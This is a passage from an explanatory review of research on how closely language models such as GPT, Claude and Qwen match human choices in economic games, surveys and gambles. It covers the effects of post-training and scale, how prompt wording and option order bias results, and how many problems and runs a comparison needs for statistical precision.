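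Three more tasks are simulation tests based on a personality survey with five possible answers to each question. The model predicts a person's answer from demographic details, the answers to earlier questions, or the answers to all 49 other questions. The remaining tasks cover inferring people's traits, playing to win, and knowledge of economics and behavioural research.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
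|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move, average error (0–100 scale) | 18.1 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| Move in a new game, average error | 27.1 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Survey answer from demographics, correct | 29.2% | 29.6% | 32.4% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| Survey answer from earlier answers, correct | 39.0% | 42.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 40.6% |
| Survey answer from all other answers, correct | 46.4% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 45.1% | 49.0% |

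On the next-move task, the newer GPT models did worse and the newer Claude model did better. The GPT comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model generation, because GPT-4.1 is a conversational model and the other two are reasoning models. Most of the increase in error came with the change from a conversational model to a reasoning model, and the error rose by only 0.9 between the two reasoning models.

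The increase in error also comes entirely from two of the eight game situations. For the player who sends money in the trust game, the error rose from 21.0 with GPT-4.1 to 35.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the public goods game, it rose from 18.3 to 35.6. In the other six situations, the two models had almost equal average errors of 17.6 and 17.4.

In both games, a player decides how much money to risk on other people's goodwill. The newer models may expect people to be more selfish than they are, but the errors don't show this directly, because overestimating generosity would also increase them.

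Claude's improvement is just as concentrated, with about four fifths of the overall gain coming from the prisoner's dilemma. Opus 4.6 wrongly predicted 32.4 percent of next moves in that game, and Opus 5 wrongly predicted 22.6 percent. Predictions for the sender in the trust game got worse. With so few games, a different selection could easily change which generation does better.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol predicted individual answers better than GPT-4.1 on all three survey tasks, by 2 to 4 points. Each task had 1,000 questions, so chance could explain part of these differences. Huang and colleagues also compared the overall distribution of predicted answers with people's, and by that measure Sol was further from people than GPT-4.1 on two of the three tasks.

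### Knowing the population without reproducing it

The newer GPT models are much better at estimating how people's choices are distributed than at reproducing that distribution with their own moves. When the models produced opening moves one at a time, the average Wasserstein distance from people's moves was 27.5 for GPT-4.1 and 24.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When they instead stated what percentage of people would choose each move, the distances were 9.7 and 6.5. Opus 5 was closer to people than Opus 4.6 when stating percentages (8.9 against 9.7), but slightly further away when producing moves (26.7 against 26.0). Researchers who need to predict how people will divide between the options may therefore do better to ask for percentages.

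Part of the difference is that the models' choices vary less than people's. The leading general-purpose models had only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human spread. The ratio barely changed between generations, from 0.62 for GPT-4.1 to 0.63 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 0.54 for Opus 4.6 to 0.53 for Opus 5. The averages did change, with Opus 5's closer to people's than Opus 4.6's, and Sol's further away than GPT-4.1's.

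In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. All nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models in the benchmark, across generations, had the same distance from people in this game, 25.8. Most likely, they all gave the same amount in every run.

### Where the strategies differ

In the beauty contest, some newer models seem to expect too much reasoning from other players. GPT-5.4's Wasserstein distance from people was 35.5, compared with 25.1 for GPT-4.1 and 19.1 for Claude Opus 5. If a model always chose 0, its distance would equal the average human choice, because every human choice would have to move down to 0. GPT-5.4's distance would therefore fit a model that nearly always chose 0 if these players averaged about 35.5. Affonso gives the typical first guess in human experiments as about 37.

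BehaviorBench also has models try to beat recorded human players in this game, given the group's earlier averages. GPT-4.1 won 17 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 won 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 percent. The two Claude Opus models won 15 and 16 percent. The newer GPT models may be better than GPT-4.1 at solving the game but worse at predicting how people play it.

Newer models can be very good at detecting patterns in an opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 computer opponents. Some opponents followed a simple rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten their own last one. The others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to counter them.

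Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the opponents with simple rules, largely because they found the pattern sooner. People who had enough rounds eventually won at similar rates. These models also did better against two of the harder opponents, where people stayed close to chance. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, got worse as the game went on, possibly because it couldn't use a long history of rounds well.

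To find out what the players did differently, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs and improves them over many attempts. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the game so far. For people and for each model, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

Each chosen program had one part that learned which moves had succeeded and another that forecast the opponent's next move. The programs differed mainly in how they made the forecast. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper and scissors overall. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move had followed each previous move, which takes nine counts instead of three, and GPT-5.1's program used 27 counts.

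Suppose an opponent usually goes from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. All three moves are equally common overall, so counting each move doesn't help a player predict the next one. Counting the nine possible pairs of consecutive moves shows that paper usually follows rock, so the player can choose scissors after the opponent plays rock. People can learn such patterns too, because the other part of their program learns from wins and losses which move works after which round, but this takes longer.

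These programs are hypotheses that fit the data, and they don't prove that a person or a model keeps such counts. The human program also describes an average player, so skilled players might track more. Still, the human program predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. Adding random mistakes to a model's moves would therefore probably not make it play like a person.

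Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of ten-round games, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 could read opponents a little but did worse than people. Ten rounds leave much less time to learn than 300, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. If they reflect a real trend, models went from worse than people to better than them in about two years, and matched human play most closely somewhere in between. Models followed the same pattern on the bat-and-ball puzzles, first making few humanlike errors, then many, then few again.

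*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes a general explanation for why models and people play differently. People have limited time and memory, so they approximate the solution to a game and miss it in systematic ways. Models were trained on text that contains the solutions to the classic games, and can reproduce them without working them out. This explanation fits GPT-5.4's apparent choice of 0 in the beauty contest and GPT-5 nano's constant defection, but not the Claude models, which often cooperate in the last round of games whose textbook solution is to defect throughout. It also doesn't fit a study in Teo's own review, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people, although the textbook answer is never to cooperate.

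## Which parts of training move a model towards or away from human behaviour?

A new release usually differs from the last in training text, size and post-training at once, so comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 can't show which of these changed the model's decisions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow cleaner comparisons. Alibaba, for example, has released many Qwen models in several sizes, often in both base and post-trained versions. The difference between the base and post-trained versions of the same model comes from post-training alone. Comparing base models of different sizes from the same generation shows the effect of size, and comparing base models of the same size from different generations shows the effect of changes in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

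In these comparisons, larger and newer base models usually predict people's decisions better. Post-training usually makes predictions worse when a model predicts one person's decisions throughout a long experiment, but it can improve them when the model predicts how a group will answer a single question.

### How much post-training costs

Binz and colleagues built Psych-201 by inviting researchers to contribute data from their experiments. It has 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many as its predecessor, Psych-101. The experiments include gambles, economic games, memory tests, moral dilemmas and many tasks in which people learn by trial and error which option gives the highest reward. A model's error is again its negative log-likelihood. The researchers scored models only on participants they had set aside for testing, at most 100 per dataset.

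They tested base and post-trained versions of Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and expressed the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average error of the post-trained model − average error of the base model) / standard deviation of the errors.

A positive d means that post-training made predictions worse. The average d across experiments was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

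Qwen's base models improved from one generation to the next, but the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions grew. The last column of the table converts each d into the chance that a randomly chosen error from the base model is smaller than one from the post-trained model, assuming both sets of errors follow bell curves of equal width.

| Generation | d | Chance that the base model's error is smaller |
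|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.04 | 51.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.13 | 53.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.16 | 54.5% |

A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, so even the Qwen 3.5 gap is modest. But a small d can still reflect a consistent difference. If post-training added 0.1 to the error on every response, and errors varied between responses with a standard deviation of 1, d would be only 0.1 even though the base model was better every time.

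The growing gap also doesn't prove that newer assistants are less like people than older ones, because assistants can get better at predicting people while their base models improve even more. Binz and colleagues compare base models with one another and each post-trained model with its own base model, so their results don't show how a Qwen 3.5 assistant compares with a Qwen 2 assistant. The trend also comes from only one developer's models.

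All the models read plain transcripts, whereas a post-trained model normally receives text with special markers around each turn of a conversation. Adding those markers made the post-trained models' predictions worse, especially in the Qwen 3 family, so the unfamiliar format doesn't explain the loss. The reasoning models, however, had to predict each response without reasoning first, so their d of 0.14 measures only how training changed their immediate predictions.

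The loss appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in the language and reasoning experiments. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language because human language is what they learned to predict, and that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts people use when they reason. Giving a model details about the participant, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, didn't make up for the loss. It changed the match by a d of between −0.02 and 0.02, and helped no more in experiments where behaviour is known to change with age.

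### Overconfident or mistaken?

Post-trained models might score worse only because they are more deterministic, giving nearly all their probability to one answer where people vary. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite a standard result for how training on ratings changes a model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/k).

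Here r is the answer's rating, k sets how closely the model must stick to its old behaviour, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 60 percent of people choose a gamble, and the base model gives the gamble a probability of 60 percent. If r/k is 2 higher for the gamble than for the sure option, the model's probability rises to 92 percent. The gamble is still its most probable answer, so it still predicts 60 percent of people correctly. But its negative log-likelihood rises from 0.67 to 1.05, because it now gives a probability of only 8 percent to the option the other 40 percent chose. If raters instead prefer the sure option by the same margin, the gamble's probability drops to 17 percent, and accuracy also falls, to 40 percent.

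The post-trained models that Binz and colleagues tested were also less accurate (see the section on scores), so greater confidence can't be the only cause. This check covered only experiments with a fixed set of options, and it doesn't show how much of the loss each cause explains. Adjusting each model's confidence to the level that best fits people, then scoring the models again, would give a better estimate.

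### Training on human choices

Post-training can also bring a model closer to people if the training data consist of human decisions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, a Llama model trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. It also generalised to new cover stories, changes to task structure and entirely new kinds of task.

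Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that were in Psych-201 but not in its training data. Its predictions were better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.48. Post-training clearly doesn't have to make a model less human-like, and when it does, the cause seems to be what developers currently train for.

### More computing power

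Base models may have improved simply because developers used more computing power to train them. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested this with 85 base models that shared one design and one collection of web text, and differed only in their size and in how much of the text they had read. Training them took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. For the best combination of size and text at each budget, the error on Psych-101 closely followed

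log(error) = a + b × log(compute),

where b is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage. Compute accounted for 97 percent of the variation in error. That figure shows how regular the improvement is, and says nothing about how close the models are to people.

The 85 models were small, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 published base models with up to 70 billion parameters. In most experiments, models that did better on general benchmarks also predicted people's behaviour better. In one trial-and-error task, the best model correctly predicted 72 percent of people's choices, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90 percent would take about 40 times as much compute. This estimate assumes that the trend continues well beyond the models they tested.

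They expect that scale alone will not help with at least a third of the experiments. In one, people had to learn how the payoffs of different options were related, and more compute did not reduce the error. In seven others, including a study of risk aversion, a lower error did not reliably go with more accurate predictions.

Ziems and colleagues then trained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and looked again at five of the hardest tasks. On four of them, including the one on risk aversion, the largest models were not detectably better than the smallest. The largest models were detectably better on two tasks where performance had improved with compute.

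This could mean that making a model larger doesn't help it learn how people treat risk, but people may also be hard to predict here. Ziems and colleagues note that a person's attitude to risk can change between sessions. If people split 60 to 40 on a gamble, a model that raises its probability for the popular option from 51 to 60 percent now matches the group exactly, but its accuracy stays at 60 percent. Comparing the errors with the lowest achievable error would help distinguish the two explanations.

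### Estimating how a group will answer

SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests how well a model estimates the way a group divided over a single question, rather than how well it follows one person through a session. Of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring 40.80 on a scale where a uniform guess gets 0 and matching the human answers gets 100. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

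The overall score is a poor guide to decisions under risk. The five best models scored between −18 and 16 on the benchmark's gambles, but between 59 and 67 on a set of American opinion questions.

Larger models did better, particularly after instruction tuning. Scores for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 rose from −12.0 with 3 billion parameters to 27.6 with 72 billion, while scores for the base versions rose only from 8.8 to 13.3. Above about 10 billion parameters, instruction-tuned models generally beat their base models. More reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason first, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer.

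Whether instruction tuning helped depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p × ln p / ln n,

where p is the share of people choosing each of the n options. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people divide evenly. Across 13 pairs of models, instruction tuning added up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an H of about 0.8 and then turned into a loss.

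With two options, an H of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. In Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 84 percent took the sure gain (an H of 0.63) and 69 percent gambled rather than accept a sure loss (an H of 0.89). If the average pattern held for these two problems, instruction tuning would improve a model's estimate of the human split on the gain problem and worsen it on the loss problem.

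Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects of instruction tuning. They estimate that it directly adds 6.5 points, probably because the model follows the task better, and subtracts 1.7 points because the model's answers become less varied. Centaur, which was trained on psychology experiments, kept more of the variety, but general instruction tuning raised the score more on these questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 1.2 as a base model, 8.5 as Centaur and 16.6 as an ordinary assistant.

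### Why the studies disagree

SimBench seems to contradict the Psych-201 results, partly because the two studies obtained probabilities differently. For SimBench, Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages. When they used the models' token probabilities instead, the scores dropped sharply, often to far below zero. Binz and colleagues used token probabilities throughout, so their results are little evidence of how well a post-trained model can describe people when asked.

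That can't be the whole explanation, because Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities for every model and still found results in both directions. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, and counted how often each type's probabilities correlated better with human decisions. They left out pairs in which a model rarely gave a valid answer or neither model predicted people well.

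| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games (bargaining, persuasion, negotiation, matrix games) | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal happened within the bargaining game, where players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. In the first round, post-trained models predicted people better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models predicted better in 82 pairs and post-trained models in 4. The pattern was the same in negotiation and persuasion, though less clear in the first round.

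The results therefore seem to depend on whether the model is shown a person's earlier choices. Base models may be better at picking up that person's habits from them, and post-trained models may be better at guessing the typical answer to an isolated question. This would also fit the other two studies, since Psych-201 transcripts contain whole sessions and SimBench questions include no earlier choices. Scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 session would test this explanation.

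Shapira and colleagues offer a related explanation, that post-training shifts models towards the behaviour described in game theory textbooks. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. A model shifted in this way will predict people well in games where they behave as the textbooks describe, and badly once they start to reward and punish each other.

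Correlation also penalises overconfident models only lightly, so it may have helped the post-trained models on lotteries and one-shot games. It can't explain why they lost the comparison on repeated games, which used the same measure.

### Does human feedback make preferences more human?

Bini and colleagues conjectured that training on human feedback explains why newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions. In the Psych-201 results, post-training made models less human-like in every type of experiment, including risky choice. This seems to count against the conjecture, although the two studies measured different things.

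Bini and colleagues counted how often a model gave the most common human answer. In the problem where 84 percent of people chose a sure 500, a model that chooses it in 70 percent of runs looks less human-like by this measure than one that chooses it in 99.9 percent. By negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, the first model does much better, scoring 0.49 against 1.11. The same change in training could therefore make a model look more human-like in their study and less human-like in one that uses negative log-likelihood, or the reverse.

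The models also differed. Those in the preference study came out between 2022 and 2024. In the Qwen generations from 2024, Qwen 2 and 2.5, post-training hardly reduced the match with human decisions. It may reduce it more now that developers train heavily for correct reasoning.

Neither study isolates human feedback. Bini and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so the change they found could have come from better pretraining, and "post-training" in Psych-201 covers several stages at once. Olmo 2 allows a closer look because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published a version after each stage. These are the SimBench scores for its three sizes:

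| Version of Olmo 2 | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After imitating example answers | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After learning which of two answers is preferred | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Learning from preferred answers improved the match with human answers in the two larger models and worsened it in the smallest. This mildly supports the conjecture, but SimBench consists largely of surveys and judgements, and the models estimated other people's answers instead of choosing for themselves. The gain could also come from the models getting better at stating percentages.

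Earlier work on biases gives some more support. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct. These included the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. But a stronger bias isn't always a closer match to human behaviour, because a model can be more biased than people are.

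Post-training may mostly bring out tendencies that a model already has. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, Olmo 7B and Google's T5 11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data.

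Before instruction tuning, the original Olmo and T5 models had little tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable, scoring 0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards, Olmo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. The swapped models mostly kept the direction of their own base model, so the base model seems to influence the direction of a bias and instruction tuning its strength.

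However, the separation between the groups was weak. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly distinct ones, grouping the models by base model scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. A similar comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral models gave the same ranking. All these models are small and old, and they were trained on the swapped data to imitate answers, so the experiment can't show what human feedback or training for reasoning would do.

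### What closed models hide

Researchers can't make these comparisons for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers don't release the base versions. All 120 pairs in the study by Shapira and colleagues are open-weight. The base models' advantage in repeated games grew with size, which suggests it might also hold for larger closed models, but nobody outside the companies can check. Where developers also withhold token probabilities, researchers can't run the prediction test on the assistant versions either.

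Researchers can still switch reasoning on and off in some closed models, but this shows only the effect of reasoning while answering, not the effect of training a model to reason. Open model families are also becoming less useful for studying the effects of training. The 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 2.5 predicted people best on Psych-201, but Alibaba has not released base models that large for its latest generations.

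## How much of a difference comes from the prompt or from chance?

Any difference between two models is measured using particular prompts and a limited number of answers. Reversing the order of two options can change which model seems closer to human decisions, and a study with few problems can find a large difference by chance.

### Order, labels and wording

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, used questions that gave a model no reason to prefer either answer. Each prompt showed three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. The researchers filled the sets at random, so a model that considered only their contents would choose the earlier of the two answer options about half the time.

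They wrote each of 180 questions in 32 ways, covering every combination of five features:

- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- a question about the "closer" or the "farther" set
- a request for an explanation or for none.

An unbiased model would score about 50 percent in every row of this table.

| Share of answers | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
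| Option listed first | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| B rather than C | 64% | 74% | 77% |
| Percent sign rather than asterisk | 77% | 54% | 77% |

GPT-4 had a stronger preference than GPT-3 for the first option and for the letter B, but almost no preference for the percent sign.

Reducing one bias could make another worse. GPT-4 chose the first option 54 percent of the time when the labels were letters and 73 percent when they were symbols. Asking for an explanation weakened GPT-4's preference for the first option, from 68 to 58 percent, but strengthened GPT-3's. GPT-4 was most biased with the most natural prompt, which used the labels A, B, C in that order and asked which set was closer. It chose B 92 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 was most biased with a prompt that used symbols.

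Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random had almost no effect, and telling Llama 3.1 the same thing made it favour the second option. Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions removed the bias, because each set appeared equally often in each position and with each label. Researchers who want to compare choice rates with people's should average the rates instead, since a majority vote turns a 55 percent preference into a 100 percent one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, also concludes that varying the order is the only workable remedy when researchers have no access to a model beyond its developer's text interface.

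*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of moral dilemmas in which just replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

Newer models are often less affected by the order of the options, but not always. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), recent models favoured the first option by only about 2 points when they first answered a question. GPT-5 mini was an exception in follow-up questions, where its answers shifted by up to 16 points towards the first option when it restated its view freely, and by up to 23 points towards the last option when it had to say yes or no.

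Asking models to explain their choices can also change the gap between them. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to maximising payoffs, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, so the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 depends partly on whether the prompt asks for an explanation, and of what kind. The split between reasoning and conversational models persisted across three different opening sentences.

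### Why one fixed prompt is not neutral

Giving both generations the same prompt seems fair, but it can favour one of them. Suppose people gamble 58 percent of the time on some problem, and two models gamble at these rates:

| | Sure option listed first | Gamble listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Newer model | 60% | 62% | 61% |

When the sure option is listed first, the newer model differs from the human rate by 2 points and the older one by 18. When the gamble is listed first, the newer model differs by 4 points and the older one by 2. Two researchers who each tested a different order would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is closer to the human rate, even if each gave both models identical prompts.

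Running every model with every prompt variant, which statisticians call a crossed design, makes it possible to separate the causes:

choice rate = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction.

On average, the newer model gambles 11 points more often than the older one, which is the difference in model effects. If the order affected both models equally, the gap would be 11 points in both orders. Instead, the gap is 20 points in one order and 2 in the other, because changing the order shifts the older model's gambling rate by 20 points and the newer model's by only 2. This change in the gap is a *model-by-prompt interaction*.

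After averaging over both orders, the older model's rate is 8 points from the human rate and the newer model's is 3 points away. This is a better comparison than using either order alone, but it makes the older model look closer to people than it is. Its rate was 40 percent in one order and 60 percent in the other, which averages to 50, but its average distance from the human rate across the two orders is 10 points. The human rate may depend on order in a similar way, so people should see both orders too.

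Bessis and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the same four sets of instructions for rating a defendant's guilt. The table shows roughly how many points higher the ratings were when the evidence of guilt came last, averaged over trials with one rating and trials with two.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.52 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| Act as a legal expert | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
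| Reason carefully | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Be ready to justify the rating | 1.36 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to order under all four sets of instructions, but the size of the gap varied. It was twice as large with the baseline instructions as with the request to be ready to justify the rating. The people in the original experiment received only the baseline instructions, so only the first row can be compared directly with the human effect of about 1.3 points.

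Rewording the prompt can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five paraphrases of the same prompt. On a test of factual correctness, models changed places in 43 percent of the comparisons between prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. The ranking never changed on a test of dialogue.

How much the prompt matters also depends on what researchers measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes 36 percent of the variation in originality to the prompt, but only 4 percent of the variation in the quantity of output. Repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 11 percent of the variation in originality and 34 percent of the variation in quantity.

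A crossed design needs several runs of each prompt to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each version of a question once. Some of the variation between versions could therefore be random, so the paper treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) applies a crossed design to current models, but for risk prediction rather than human decisions. The study sent seven prompts to 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models, 30 times each on four datasets, and compared an older set of models with a newer one under each prompt. Only the older set includes small models, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a difference between the sets could reflect tier as well as generation. Comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5.5, or Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5, would avoid this problem.

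### Tuning the prompt for one model

Researchers often adjust a prompt until the model's answers look sensible, then reuse it when a new model comes out. In the example above, someone who tuned the prompt on the older model would list the gamble first, because that brings the model within 2 points of people. The newer model would look worse with that prompt, although it is as close to people with its own best prompt and much closer with the other one.

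*One prompt is not enough* (2026) measured this kind of advantage for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their default prompts noticeably changed the rankings. A developer could cause this unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, shows how much researchers can tune simulations of people. An influential earlier study had GPT-3 predict people's answers to some questions in a survey about the 2016 US election from their answers to others. It then checked whether the simulated answers were related to one another in the same way as the real ones, and the strengths of the two sets of relationships correlated at 0.72.

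Cummins repeated the exercise with 500 of the respondents and 66 set-ups, which varied the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the style of the prompt and the amount of information about each person. Thirteen set-ups produced too few usable answers. In the other 53, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the best result, although the test also included GPT-5 mini. Cummins found no general advantage for newer models, either here or in another study in the same paper that used different questions.

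### Repeated runs and temperature

Even with a fixed prompt, a model's choice rate is only an estimate. If its true rate on a problem is p and researchers run it n times, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random miss, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model makes a given choice with probability p = 0.5, the standard error of its measured choice rate is 16 percentage points for 10 runs, 9 points for 30 and 1.6 points for 1,000. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times as large, or 22 points with 10 runs each.

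*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its method by comparing two samples of answers from one model as if they came from different models. This shows how large a difference the method finds when the model is the same.

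Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the random variation, but it also changes what researchers are measuring. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example that applies equally well to gambles. Suppose a model's gambling rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 33 and 100 percent across many problems, and average 67 percent. At temperature 0, the model always gambles on problems where its rate was above 50 percent and never gambles on the rest, so its average rises to 75 percent. The variance between problems also grows about fivefold, and running the model more times on the same problems cannot reduce it.

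When token probabilities are available, reading p from them avoids the random variation. Otherwise, Miller recommends leaving the temperature unchanged and averaging repeated runs.

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably produce human variety either. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model at temperature 1 gave the highest rating in every trial with the word "only", whereas people's ratings varied. Sampling adds little variety when one answer has nearly all of the probability. In one of the operations experiments that Zhang and colleagues simulated, models reproduced the human effect poorly at the default temperature but matched it at higher ones. Whether a model passes such a test can therefore depend on its temperature, which has no human counterpart.

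Random variation can also bias a comparison between generations. If a model gambles on a problem with probability p, estimating that probability from n runs adds an average of p(1 − p)/n to the squared distance from people. With 10 runs, that is 0.025 for a model that gambles half of the time and zero for a model that always gives the same answer. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models are generally more decisive than conversational ones, so using too few runs can make newer reasoning models look better than they should. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) for each problem, where p̂ is the observed rate, corrects this bias.

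### More problems or more runs?

Running the same few problems more often doesn't show how models would behave on other problems. Suppose two models answer the same K problems n times each, and their true difference varies between problems with a standard deviation of s. If both have choice rates near p, the variance of their average difference is

s²/K + 2p(1 − p)/(Kn).

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from random variation between runs. The formula is a special case of one in Miller's paper. The standard error is the square root of the total, shown here for s = 0.25 and p = 0.5.

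| Problems | Runs per problem | Total runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.145 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.043 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.031 |

An estimate from 60 problems is more than three times as precise as one from three problems, even with a fifth as many runs. Three problems are also too few to estimate s well. Allowing for this widens the three-problem study's 95 percent margin from about 28 points either way to about 62, so the study could miss almost any realistic difference.

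If a claim concerns only the problems in the study, the first term disappears and the standard error for the three problems would be 0.013. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving test whose questions are published in advance, where only those questions matter. Claims about attitudes to risk usually extend beyond the problems tested.

Wang measured both kinds of error across many benchmarks and found that variation between runs was usually the larger when two models answered the same questions once each, so averaging several runs helped a lot. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing answers question by question and averaging repeated runs reduced the smallest difference that researchers could reliably detect between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

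These benchmarks have right answers, and models tend to find the same questions difficult. For decision problems, s may be larger, because a new generation can become more cautious on one gamble and less cautious on another. In the example above, the two terms are equal at eight runs per problem, and further runs bring little improvement.

Different versions of a problem don't count as separate problems. The 324 questions that Ge and colleagues asked each model came from only three pairs of gambles. If 60 questions consist of ten versions of each of six problems, and the results for two versions of the same problem correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average result is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for 60 independent questions. The 60 questions then give only about as much information as 11 independent ones.

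Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating related questions as a group. Miller found that the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models, which suits studies of several model generations.

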